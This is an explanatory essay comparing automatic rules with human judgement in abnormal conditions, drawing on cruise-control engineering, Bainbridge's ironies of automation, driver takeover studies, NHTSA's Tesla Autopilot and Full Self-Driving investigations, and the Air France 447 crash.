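# Can fixed rules replace human judgement when conditions are not routine? The comparison with cruise control, autopilots and self-driving cars

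## The question and the terms it needs

Automatic control leaves an action to a device or procedure set up in advance. Cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver has chosen, an autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading, and economists have written formulas that turn figures for inflation and output into an interest rate. In most such fields, a person is also there to take over when conditions are not normal. A long argument about rules and judgement centres on whether this human backup is needed and whether it works when called on.

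People who defend human judgement in finance, medicine and government often compare it with driving. They say a machine can hold the speed on an open road, but a person should take the wheel when something unusual happens. Normal conditions repeat, so engineers can test and correct a procedure on thousands of similar cases until they can count on it to be quicker and steadier than a tired person. Abnormal conditions do not repeat in that way. The procedure will still produce an action, but nobody has tested that action in similar circumstances, and the most important fact may not be among its inputs. A person can take in a fact that nobody listed, consider what the procedure was for, and depart from it. The argument requires only that people do better than machines in the cases for which nobody prepared the machine.

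Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, take much the same view. They write that stopping at a red light is a good decision that follows a rule, while driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash is a good decision that overrides one. When a situation falls outside the scope of an automatic system, they hold that a human must still be responsible. A society can, however, decide that it wants a rule kept even in an emergency. German law, as they understood it, forbade breaking the speed limit even to save a life, because one may not endanger another person to do so.

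### Rules, discretion and three kinds of abnormal case

A *rule* here means a procedure, fixed before the situation arises, that turns inputs into an action. It may be a few lines of code, a clause in a statute, or a model trained on past data. *Discretion* means a decision that a person makes at the time, with freedom to weigh facts that no rule listed. People can follow rules too, as a pilot does when working through a printed checklist. *Non-routine conditions* are situations that the rule's makers did not foresee, or that come up too rarely for anyone to have tested the rule on them.

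Some non-routine cases are rare but foreseen, such as a tyre bursting on the motorway. Many drivers never experience this, but every car maker knows it happens, and someone can write down the right response in advance: keep the car straight, slow down and pull onto the shoulder. People and machines lack practice in such cases.

In other cases the makers foresaw the situation, but the machine fails to recognise it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A member of staff looks through the car's cameras and sees an empty bag. The rule for empty bags is simply to drive on, but the car doesn't apply it because the software has classed the bag as an obstacle. *Why Autonomous Vehicles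 Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder example of the same problem, in which the car must tell a queue of traffic from a procession.

There are also cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a resident stands in the road just before a bend, holding up a tablecloth, because a power line has come down on the far side and she has not yet managed to phone anyone. No driving manual covers this signal, but nearly every driver would stop. Once a designer reads about such a case, they can add it to the list of foreseen ones. "Unforeseen" therefore describes what the makers knew on a certain date, and the same event can be unforeseen one year and routine a few years later.

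These cases need different remedies. Drills and simulation help with the burst tyre, and better perception helps with the bag. A designer can handle the tablecloth only by giving a very general instruction, such as "stop if unsure", or by leaving the decision to a person.

### Noticing, deciding, acting in time

Handling an abnormal situation involves three tasks, which are noticing that it is abnormal, deciding what to do, and acting in time to help. Different parties can do them. When the tyre bursts, the person in the driver's seat does all three by feeling the car pull to one side, choosing the shoulder and steering there. With the empty bag, the car's software notices that it cannot go on, the car acts by stopping, and a distant employee decides what to do. A comparison based only on whether a human was involved misses this division of tasks, which often determines whether the arrangement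 worked.

Engineers have names for the usual ways of dividing tasks between people and machines. A *human in the loop* must approve before the machine can act, as when a bank's software prepares a payment and a clerk releases it, so the machine can go no faster than the person. A *human on the loop* watches a machine that acts by itself and may intervene, which removes the delay but makes the outcome depend on how well the person watches. The *fallback* is the person or system that must act when the automatic system reaches its limit, and a *takeover* is the moment when a person resumes control. A *safe stop* is a state in which the system can wait without doing much harm, such as a car parked at the kerb. SAE International calls this a "minimal risk condition", and its standard allows this to be a stop in the car's own lane, which other road users may not find safe.

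SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how they divide the driving between the human and the system. Below Level 5, an automated system works only within its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Warnings or momentary help at most | Driver | Driver |
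| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed, not both | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed together | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | All the driving, within its domain | System | A person in reserve, who must respond when alerted |
| 4, high automation | All the driving, within its domain | System | System |
| 5, full automation | All the driving, on any road a human driver could manage | System | System |

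Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it does not respond to anything outside the car. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, is Level 1. Up to Level 2 the person is on the loop, and *Driving Automation Definitions* explains in plain language that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. The levels describe duties rather than conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver in SAE International's scheme.

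Level 3 puts the common argument into practice. The system drives in the conditions for which it was built, and when it meets something else, such as a crash scene, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds. That person need not watch the road before the alert. SAE International requires only "receptivity", which it compares to being able to respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it. Whether several seconds are enough depends on how long drivers need to take over, and measured times vary a good deal. Car makers have become less interested in Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same with two models, and that Stellantis had shelved its system in 2025. The analysts blamed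 high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and the maker's liability for what happens at Level 3, so these decisions are not direct evidence of how well drivers take over.

At Level 4 nobody in the car has any duty, and the system must reach a safe stop by itself. Waymo's driverless taxis are at this level. People can still help through *remote assistance*, in which staff at a distance answer questions from the car without steering it continuously. The employee who identified the empty bag was doing this, and was in the loop at that moment because the car waited for the answer. No system had reached Level 5 at the start of 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a short guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

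### From Fitts's list to Bainbridge's ironies

The idea of giving people and machines the work that suits each is much older than the driverless car. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, since known as Fitts's list.

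Six of the statements favour people, who are better at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. The other five favour machines, which are better at responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

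Some of these entries are out of date, most obviously long-term storage. Yet de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later, despite criticism of it. Function allocation means deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. Anyone who says that machines should handle the routine and people the exceptions is restating the Fitts list.

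The classic objection came from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants, power stations and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. Operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designers could not work out how to automate, and the designers have often given little thought to helping anyone perform them. The operators must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

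Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes the setting of a process smoothly, with few movements, whereas a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. When he has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. He therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has reduced his skill and the emergency has added to his workload.

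Understanding fades too. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they acquire this sort of knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her time were living off the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. There is a short-term version of the same loss. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter of an hour to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has had no such half hour, and decides on very little information. (Later researchers have measured the loss of skill directly, in medicine among other fields.)

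Monitoring is worse in her account, though it looks easier. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster and on more factors than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and has no good standard for that.

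Written procedures cannot fill the gap because they never cover every possibility. Bainbridge remarks that managers train operators to follow instructions and then put them into the system to supply intelligence. Her last irony is that the automatic systems that fail least may need the greatest spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice. The companies that run driverless cars are in a similar position. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) issued voluntary guidance on qualifying remote assistants, including recurrent and remedial training.

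Bainbridge therefore objected that Fitts's list treats abilities as fixed, when the division of labour itself weakens people's judgement. Writers on the subject had counted graceful degradation as a human advantage, because people get gradually worse where a machine would simply stop. Bainbridge did not want machines to copy this. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

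Her paper relies on reasoning and other people's experiments, and does not count how often takeovers go wrong. Some of the experiments she cites found benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but overall control in a busy cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots facing an emergency in a real aircraft reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. She did not want everything returned to manual control. For failures that run their course within a few seconds, she thought the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Where a process can run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it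 down by hand. For failures in between, responses practised on a simulator can give the operator more time. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, doing it automatically is the obvious choice, but that does not apply to an aircraft in flight.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extended the argument to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design, which they argued can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

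### Three positions

One answer to the opening question is that people should decide in abnormal conditions, since only a person can weigh a fact that the rules leave out. Cases where the person noticed too late, or took over and made matters worse, count against this answer.

The opposite answer is that better rules can also cover abnormal conditions. Engineers can simulate a burst tyre as often as they like, each incident adds to the situations they can plan for, and a default such as stopping handles those they did not foresee. Cases count against this view when a rule, including the default, did harm in a situation that an ordinary person on the spot would have understood.

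The third position, which is closest to Bainbridge's, is that neither rules nor people work without the other. Rules need people to catch what the makers missed, and people are useful in a crisis only if they keep doing some of the ordinary work. This position is the easiest of the three to agree with and the hardest to test, because almost any outcome fits the claim that both matter. A case in which either rules or people noticed, decided and acted well entirely alone would be evidence against it.

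## Cruise control and driver assistance

Ordinary cruise control works by feedback. A sensor measures the car's speed, a small computer subtracts that from the speed the driver chose, and the difference, the speed error, determines how far the throttle opens. If e is the error and u the throttle opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), the usual rule is

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(s) ds

The integral runs from the moment the driver switches the system on until now, and engineers choose the constants Kp and Ki. The first term, called proportional, responds to the present error. The second, called integral, adds up all the past error. This sum is the distance by which the car has fallen behind an imaginary car that held the chosen speed throughout.

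With the proportional term alone, the car would always run slightly below the set speed, because zero error would mean zero throttle and a car needs some throttle even on the flat. The integral term supplies that throttle. It grows while the car is too slow and holds steady once the error is zero. On a gentle climb it grows a little more, then steadies again. The formula needs no term for slopes, headwinds or a caravan on the tow bar, because they all show up as speed error. Feedback can therefore correct for causes that nobody listed, as long as the throttle can open further.

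A steep hill can make cruise control overshoot its set speed. Suppose Kp is 0.1 per metre per second, Ki is 0.01 per metre, and the car needs a throttle opening of 0.2 to hold 30 m/s (108 km/h) on the flat. It then climbs a hill where even full throttle holds only 25 m/s. Each second, it falls another five metres behind an imaginary car that keeps to 30 m/s, so 20 seconds at 25 m/s raise the integral term by 1.0, from 0.2 to at least 1.2. The throttle cannot open beyond 1, but the integral term keeps growing. When the car is back at 30 m/s after the crest, the proportional term is zero but the integral term is still above 1, so the throttle stays wide open on a flat road. The car then exceeds 30 m/s until it has made up the distance it lost on the hill.

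Engineers call this integral windup, and Karl Åström and Richard Murray use a cruise control on a hill to teach it in their textbook *Feedback Systems*. One remedy is to stop adding up the error while the throttle is at its limit. This prevents the overshoot, but the car still climbs at 25 m/s because changing the rule doesn't increase the engine's power. The driver is a good fallback here because they have been steering the whole time and can hear the engine labouring and see the traffic coming up behind.

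### Following another car

Adaptive cruise control keeps the chosen speed on a clear road. Behind another vehicle, it "slows or accelerates as necessary" to keep its distance (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). The driver usually sets that distance as a time. A gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres at 30 m/s and 22.5 metres at half that speed, so the car behind has the same time to respond at any speed. The controller brakes or accelerates according to the difference between the actual and chosen gaps and the difference in speed between the two cars.

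Many of these systems find the car ahead by radar. Radar measures distance well, and it measures closing speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something approaching or receding. It is much worse at measuring direction, especially height. For a car travelling at 30 m/s, an overhead sign, a drain cover, the barrier on the outside of a bend and a stopped lorry all approach at 30 m/s, and a coarse radar cannot reliably tell which of them is in the lane. A car that braked for all of them would be braking constantly. Designers therefore tended to have the software discard echoes from stationary objects unless the radar had earlier tracked them moving. This works when the car in front slows and stops, but fails when that car changes lane and there is a stationary one beyond it. Newer systems that combine radar with cameras respond to more stationary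 vehicles, though drivers still cannot rely on them to do so.

Unneeded braking is a problem, and cameras cause it too. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Complaints about unexplained sudden braking in its 2021 and 2022 models then rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by February 2022, according to The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* (2026). NHTSA investigated for four years and closed the case in 2026, after reports had dropped to 45 in 2024 and three in early 2026. It gave the low demonstrated hazard as one reason, but added that it had not ruled out a defect. Designers can reduce these complaints by making the system less ready to brake, but it will then hit more stopped vehicles.

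### A stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s first detects a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes steady braking of v²/2d, which here is 900/200, or 4.5 m/s², well within what brakes can do. Adaptive cruise control brakes more gently, partly for comfort and partly because braking hard for a false alarm could cause a rear-end crash. The international standard for these systems, ISO 15622, limits average braking to 3.5 m/s² at motorway speeds. At that limit, the square of the car's speed falls from 900 to 200 over the 100 metres, and the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h.

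If the system discards the stopped vehicle, only the driver can respond. A driver who brakes after one second has 70 metres left and must slow at 900/140, or about 6.4 m/s². Good tyres on a dry road can manage about 8 m/s², so the car stops, though on a wet road it might not. A driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds has 25 metres left and must slow at 18 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. At 8 m/s², the driver has about a second and a half from when the vehicle first appears to start braking.

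The system and the driver can also share the braking. If the system starts braking at 3.5 m/s² at once and the driver takes over after 2.5 seconds, the car has slowed to about 21 m/s and has 36 metres left. The driver then needs 6.3 m/s², which a dry road allows. Either alone would have hit the vehicle, but together they avoid the crash. This supports the view that neither rules nor people are sufficient alone. Avoiding the crash also requires a system that responds to stationary vehicles, and a driver who presses the pedal hard instead of trusting the system's braking.

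### How quickly drivers take over

In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies of drivers resuming control from automation, most of them in simulators, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already taken over control earlier in the same experiment, or if the warning was a sound or vibration rather than only a light. At 30 m/s a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds.

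Takeover times also vary widely around the average. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took back control with no emergency or time pressure, and their times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) reviews research in which dense traffic affected both the speed and the quality of takeovers, while fog made no significant difference. These times are for drivers who received an alert. In the example above, the software has discarded the stopped vehicle, so the driver gets no alert and must first notice the danger.

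Drivers need to pay attention to notice problems, and they pay less attention as they get used to driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent cars with driver assistance to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month and filmed them. Drivers of the car that could keep itself in lane as well as control its speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were about twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample was small, but the change came during ordinary use on real roads.

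Monitoring the system also takes effort. In their review, Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi, who found that partial automation did not significantly reduce mental workload compared with manual driving. Other studies in the review found that drivers were drowsier and less aware of the situation, and spent more time on things other than driving. These findings agree with Bainbridge's claim that watching an automatic system is harder than it looks.

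Drivers do better when they choose for themselves when to use the system. Halin and colleagues put 29 people through six simulated drives of about eight minutes each, with light traffic, heavy traffic, or heavy traffic and roadworks. Drivers could switch adaptive cruise control on and off, and they used it less of the time on the more complex drives. Mental arithmetic, which stood in for a demanding phone call, had no significant effect on their use of it. An important limitation is that, unlike in a real car, pressing the brake did not switch the system off. Still, people seem to adjust more readily to difficulty they can see on the road than to a lapse in their own attention.

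For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla owners about when and why they switched off Autopilot, which steers and holds speed and distance, or an early version of the more ambitious Full Self-Driving. Many did so before anything had gone wrong, because the weather was bad, the road was unusual or they expected the software to fail. Others took over after jerky steering or a missed red light. Sometimes the car switched off its own automation without the driver knowing why. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, so their sample was 91 per cent male, included many engineers and probably knew the system better than most owners do.

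If drivers routinely take over in difficult conditions, crash rates for automated miles will look good however well or badly the software drives. Tesla's own figures have this problem. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), an article from Teslarati, a news site that covers the company closely, reports that cars using Full Self-Driving went between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles per crash serious enough to set off an airbag. Tesla's estimate for the average American car is 699,000 miles, and Teslas driven by hand with their safety features on went about 2.1 million. The advantage is therefore about sevenfold over the average car, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times over Teslas driven by hand. Even the second comparison is between miles for which drivers chose the system and miles for which they did not, and it measures the car and its driver together.

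The insurer-funded IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation and reported in 2024 that they had no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. Crash and claims records seldom show whether the system was on, so the studies could have missed a small benefit on motorways. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that a lane-keeping system supervised by a human is much safer than a driver with ordinary safety features.

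### Tesla Autopilot

The largest body of evidence on drivers as a fallback comes from Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system whose driver must watch the road throughout. The regulator, NHTSA, opened the investigation that produced this evidence on 13 August 2021, according to its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*. The investigation began with 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) recounts. Investigators then reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault or Autopilot turning out to be off, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

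In 211 crashes, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the danger in 109 of them. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for between five and ten seconds in another 40, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 crashes with records of what the driver did, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. A car travelling at 30 m/s is 150 metres from an obstacle five seconds before reaching it, so a driver who is watching can stop gently.

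In 145 crashes, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road and left its lane. In the remaining 111, the driver had turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to, while the cruise control stayed on. These drivers seem not to have known that they had taken over the steering, and their cars drifted off the road at speed with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 such cases that NHTSA studied most closely, the car crashed within five seconds of the override.

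All of this evidence comes from crashes, so it does not show how often drivers caught a hazard in time. The regulator also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla learns of a crash by mobile signal, mainly when an airbag or similar device fires, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve airbags. The evidence does establish why the human backup failed in these cases. Most drivers had enough time to react but weren't looking, and the car's checks did not detect their inattention because the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged.

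NHTSA laid much of the blame on the design. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to correct its steering and turned off its automatic steering if they persisted, whereas competing systems allowed the correction and then resumed. The regulator thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved, and that the name "Autopilot" suggested the car did not need them. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Drivers are still legally responsible, but in August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the blame for a 2019 Autopilot crash. A federal judge upheld the verdict, worth about $243 million, in February 2026.

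Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, though it disputed the analysis by the regulator, NHTSA. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, a simpler way to switch the steering on and off, extra checks, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Whether the update worked is less clear, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry in April 2024 into whether it was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes among updated cars. When NHTSA's testers blocked the cabin camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began.

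### Full Self-Driving, up to late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights as well as motorways. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver has to spot a wider range of mistakes, some of which leave less time to react than a stationary vehicle ahead does. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (October 2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars that went through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic, and several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted on the problem. Some cars stopped correctly at a red light and then went through it, at a point when a supervising driver would have had most reason to relax. NHTSA began investigating whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. As of March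 2026 Tesla had not answered all of its questions, and NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to do so.

Another inquiry concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which impair a system that relies entirely on cameras. Tesla has software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software either failed to detect the deterioration or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that an improved version might have affected three of the nine. The regulator upgraded the case in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million cars. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raised the possibility that the drivers had not known that conditions were beyond the system, or that they had to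 avoid the hazard themselves. It asked Tesla how much time passes between fog or glare first coming into view, the alert, and the system's disengagement. The drivers could presumably see the glare or fog, but they could not see its effect on the software.

Several crashes later in the year remain unresolved. On 19 June a Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counted nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations into such crashes since 2016. On 13 October a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told police that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends reported the case.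 According to the owner's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring does not work if the driver wears sunglasses or the light is poor. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes from partly redacted federal filings. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash, and in most of these cases the public cannot check whether it did.

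### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a strong argument for the view that better rules can handle abnormal conditions. It does nothing in normal driving and brakes hard when a collision is close and the driver has not responded enough. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which car makers and NHTSA pool their data, published a study of 98 million vehicles. Cars with the system ran into the back of another vehicle 46 per cent less often than cars without it among models from 2015 to 2017, and 52 per cent less often among those from 2021 to 2023, so the rule is improving. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction was only about 9 per cent.

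Emergency braking can respond to a stationary vehicle that adaptive cruise control would ignore, partly because it can act later. In the earlier example, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 56 metres to stop, so the system can wait until impact is less than two seconds away. By then an overhead sign is at a clearly different angle from a car in the lane, and the software has had more time to check. The right response also does not depend on why something is in the road. A tyre, a fallen tree and a parked fire engine all call for braking, so a single rule can cover causes its designers did not anticipate.

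Automatic emergency braking also reverses the usual division of labour. The person does the ordinary driving and stays in practice, while the machine handles emergencies that are over too quickly for a person to take over. Bainbridge wanted automatic responses for failures of this sort. Autopilot, by contrast, does the ordinary driving and leaves emergencies to a person who may have been idle for an hour. Emergency braking has the clearer record in the evidence from insurers and regulators.

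That success does not extend to every emergency. NHTSA's rule of April 2024 requires that, by September 2029, new cars be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour (100 km/h), slightly less than the speed in the example. Teslas have emergency braking, but the 211 frontal crashes still happened. Braking also doesn't help a car that is sliding off a wet bend, and stopping is the wrong response when a car is already halfway through a red light.

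### What the cruise-control comparison assumes

People who say that the machine should hold the speed and the driver should handle the unexpected are usually thinking of ordinary cruise control, which suits their argument unusually well. It has a single goal, which a sensor can measure many times a second, so any failure at the task shows up as a speed error. Adaptive cruise control already has to balance speed against distance and missed obstacles against false alarms. A system that chooses lanes and obeys traffic lights has no single error to measure, and a car can hold its speed perfectly while it runs a red light.

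Drivers also know what cruise control can't do. It never brakes for a queue, so they don't expect it to. Adaptive cruise control brakes for nearly every car ahead, and drivers learn to rely on that without learning which objects the software discards. What a camera-based system can handle changes with the light and with each software update, and drivers may have no way to learn its limits until it fails.

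A driver using cruise control watches the road because they still have to steer. Steering keeps them informed and in practice, without an alarm or camera to enforce their attention. Lane-keeping systems take over the steering but still require the driver to watch the road. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, the driver had at least five seconds to see the hazard.

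## Two airliners in 2009 and the crews who took over

Airline pilots are a fairer test than motorists of how well people can take over from automation. They rehearse emergencies in simulators, fly in pairs and know that they may have to take the controls at any moment. In 2009 two Airbus crews had to do so without warning. The first crew landed in a river after both engines lost thrust, and everyone survived. The second crew's aircraft had nothing wrong with its engines, wings or controls, but it crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

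### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It had three pilots so that one could rest while the others flew. Shortly after two in the morning, universal time, the captain went to rest and left the two co-pilots in the cockpit. They were cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, near the belt of storms around the equator. Searchers raised the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, uses them to reconstruct what happened.

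An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face forwards. Air rushing into a tube raises the pressure inside, and computers calculate the speed from the difference between that pressure and the pressure of the undisturbed air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on flight 447. At 2:10:05 the measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, and then the system that controls engine thrust did too.

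The flight controls changed too. On this kind of Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. A stall happens when the angle at which the air meets the wing, the *angle of attack*, becomes so large that the airflow breaks away and the wing loses lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose. Without reliable speeds, the computers switched to "alternate law", which lacks this protection and changes how the aircraft responds when the pilot rolls it left or right.

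The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over. The aircraft had started to roll to the right, and he corrected it by moving the stick almost from one stop to the other. He also pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and a stall warning sounded twice, briefly. The left-hand speed display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and began reading out fault messages. He then noticed that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. The co-pilot at the controls pushed the nose down a little, but the climb continued.

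At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again and kept sounding. The pilot flying selected full thrust and went on pulling back. About 15 seconds later all three speed displays were working again and agreed on 185 knots, far too slow for that height. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the other co-pilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. When the captain returned about five seconds later, they were falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute.

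At about that moment the stall warning stopped, after 54 seconds. The angle of attack was now above 40 degrees, and air was striking the probes so obliquely that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid and so could not give a stall warning. Some 35 seconds later the pilot flying pushed the stick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. It had been silent while he held the nose up, and the right action set it off. Nobody can tell whether this influenced him, but anyone who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pushing forward was a mistake.

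The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still 16 degrees above the horizon. It was falling at 10,912 feet a minute (about 108 knots) and moving forwards over the sea at 107 knots, so it was descending at about 45 degrees. If wind is ignored, the air was meeting the wing at roughly 60 degrees. No instrument showed the pilots this angle.

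### Why the crew did not recognise the stall

When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots could tell that something was wrong, but not what. BEA thought that any crew would have been surprised. No message on the fault display identified unreliable speed as the problem. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, so the pilots may have thought the danger was flying too fast. A pilot who believes that will tend to raise the nose.

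They also had reasons to doubt the stall warning. An Airbus in normal law cannot stall, so the warning would have made little sense to a pilot who had not yet realised that the mode had changed. BEA looked at earlier flights on which A330s and the similar A340s had lost their speed readings in the cruise, and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant. On flight 447 another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The bars that show the pilot where to point the nose disappeared and then came back, and at one point they indicated that he should pull up.

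The cockpit made it difficult for one pilot to catch the other's mistakes. Neither could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick, and in cloud at night there was no horizon outside. The co-pilot who was not flying noticed the climb, but he asked only for a descent, without giving a height or a nose angle to aim for, and then went back to looking for the fault. He switched the right-hand display to another source of data to help his colleague, but this showed the pilot flying a wrong speed for longer. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do.

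Air France had a written procedure for unreliable speed readings. Above 10,000 feet, its emergency manoeuvre amounted to setting the nose five degrees up and the engines to climb thrust. Both co-pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but without any of the fault messages that appeared that night. Airlines usually taught the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude. Neither co-pilot called for it. No crew on the earlier flights that BEA studied had carried it out either, and all of them had landed safely.

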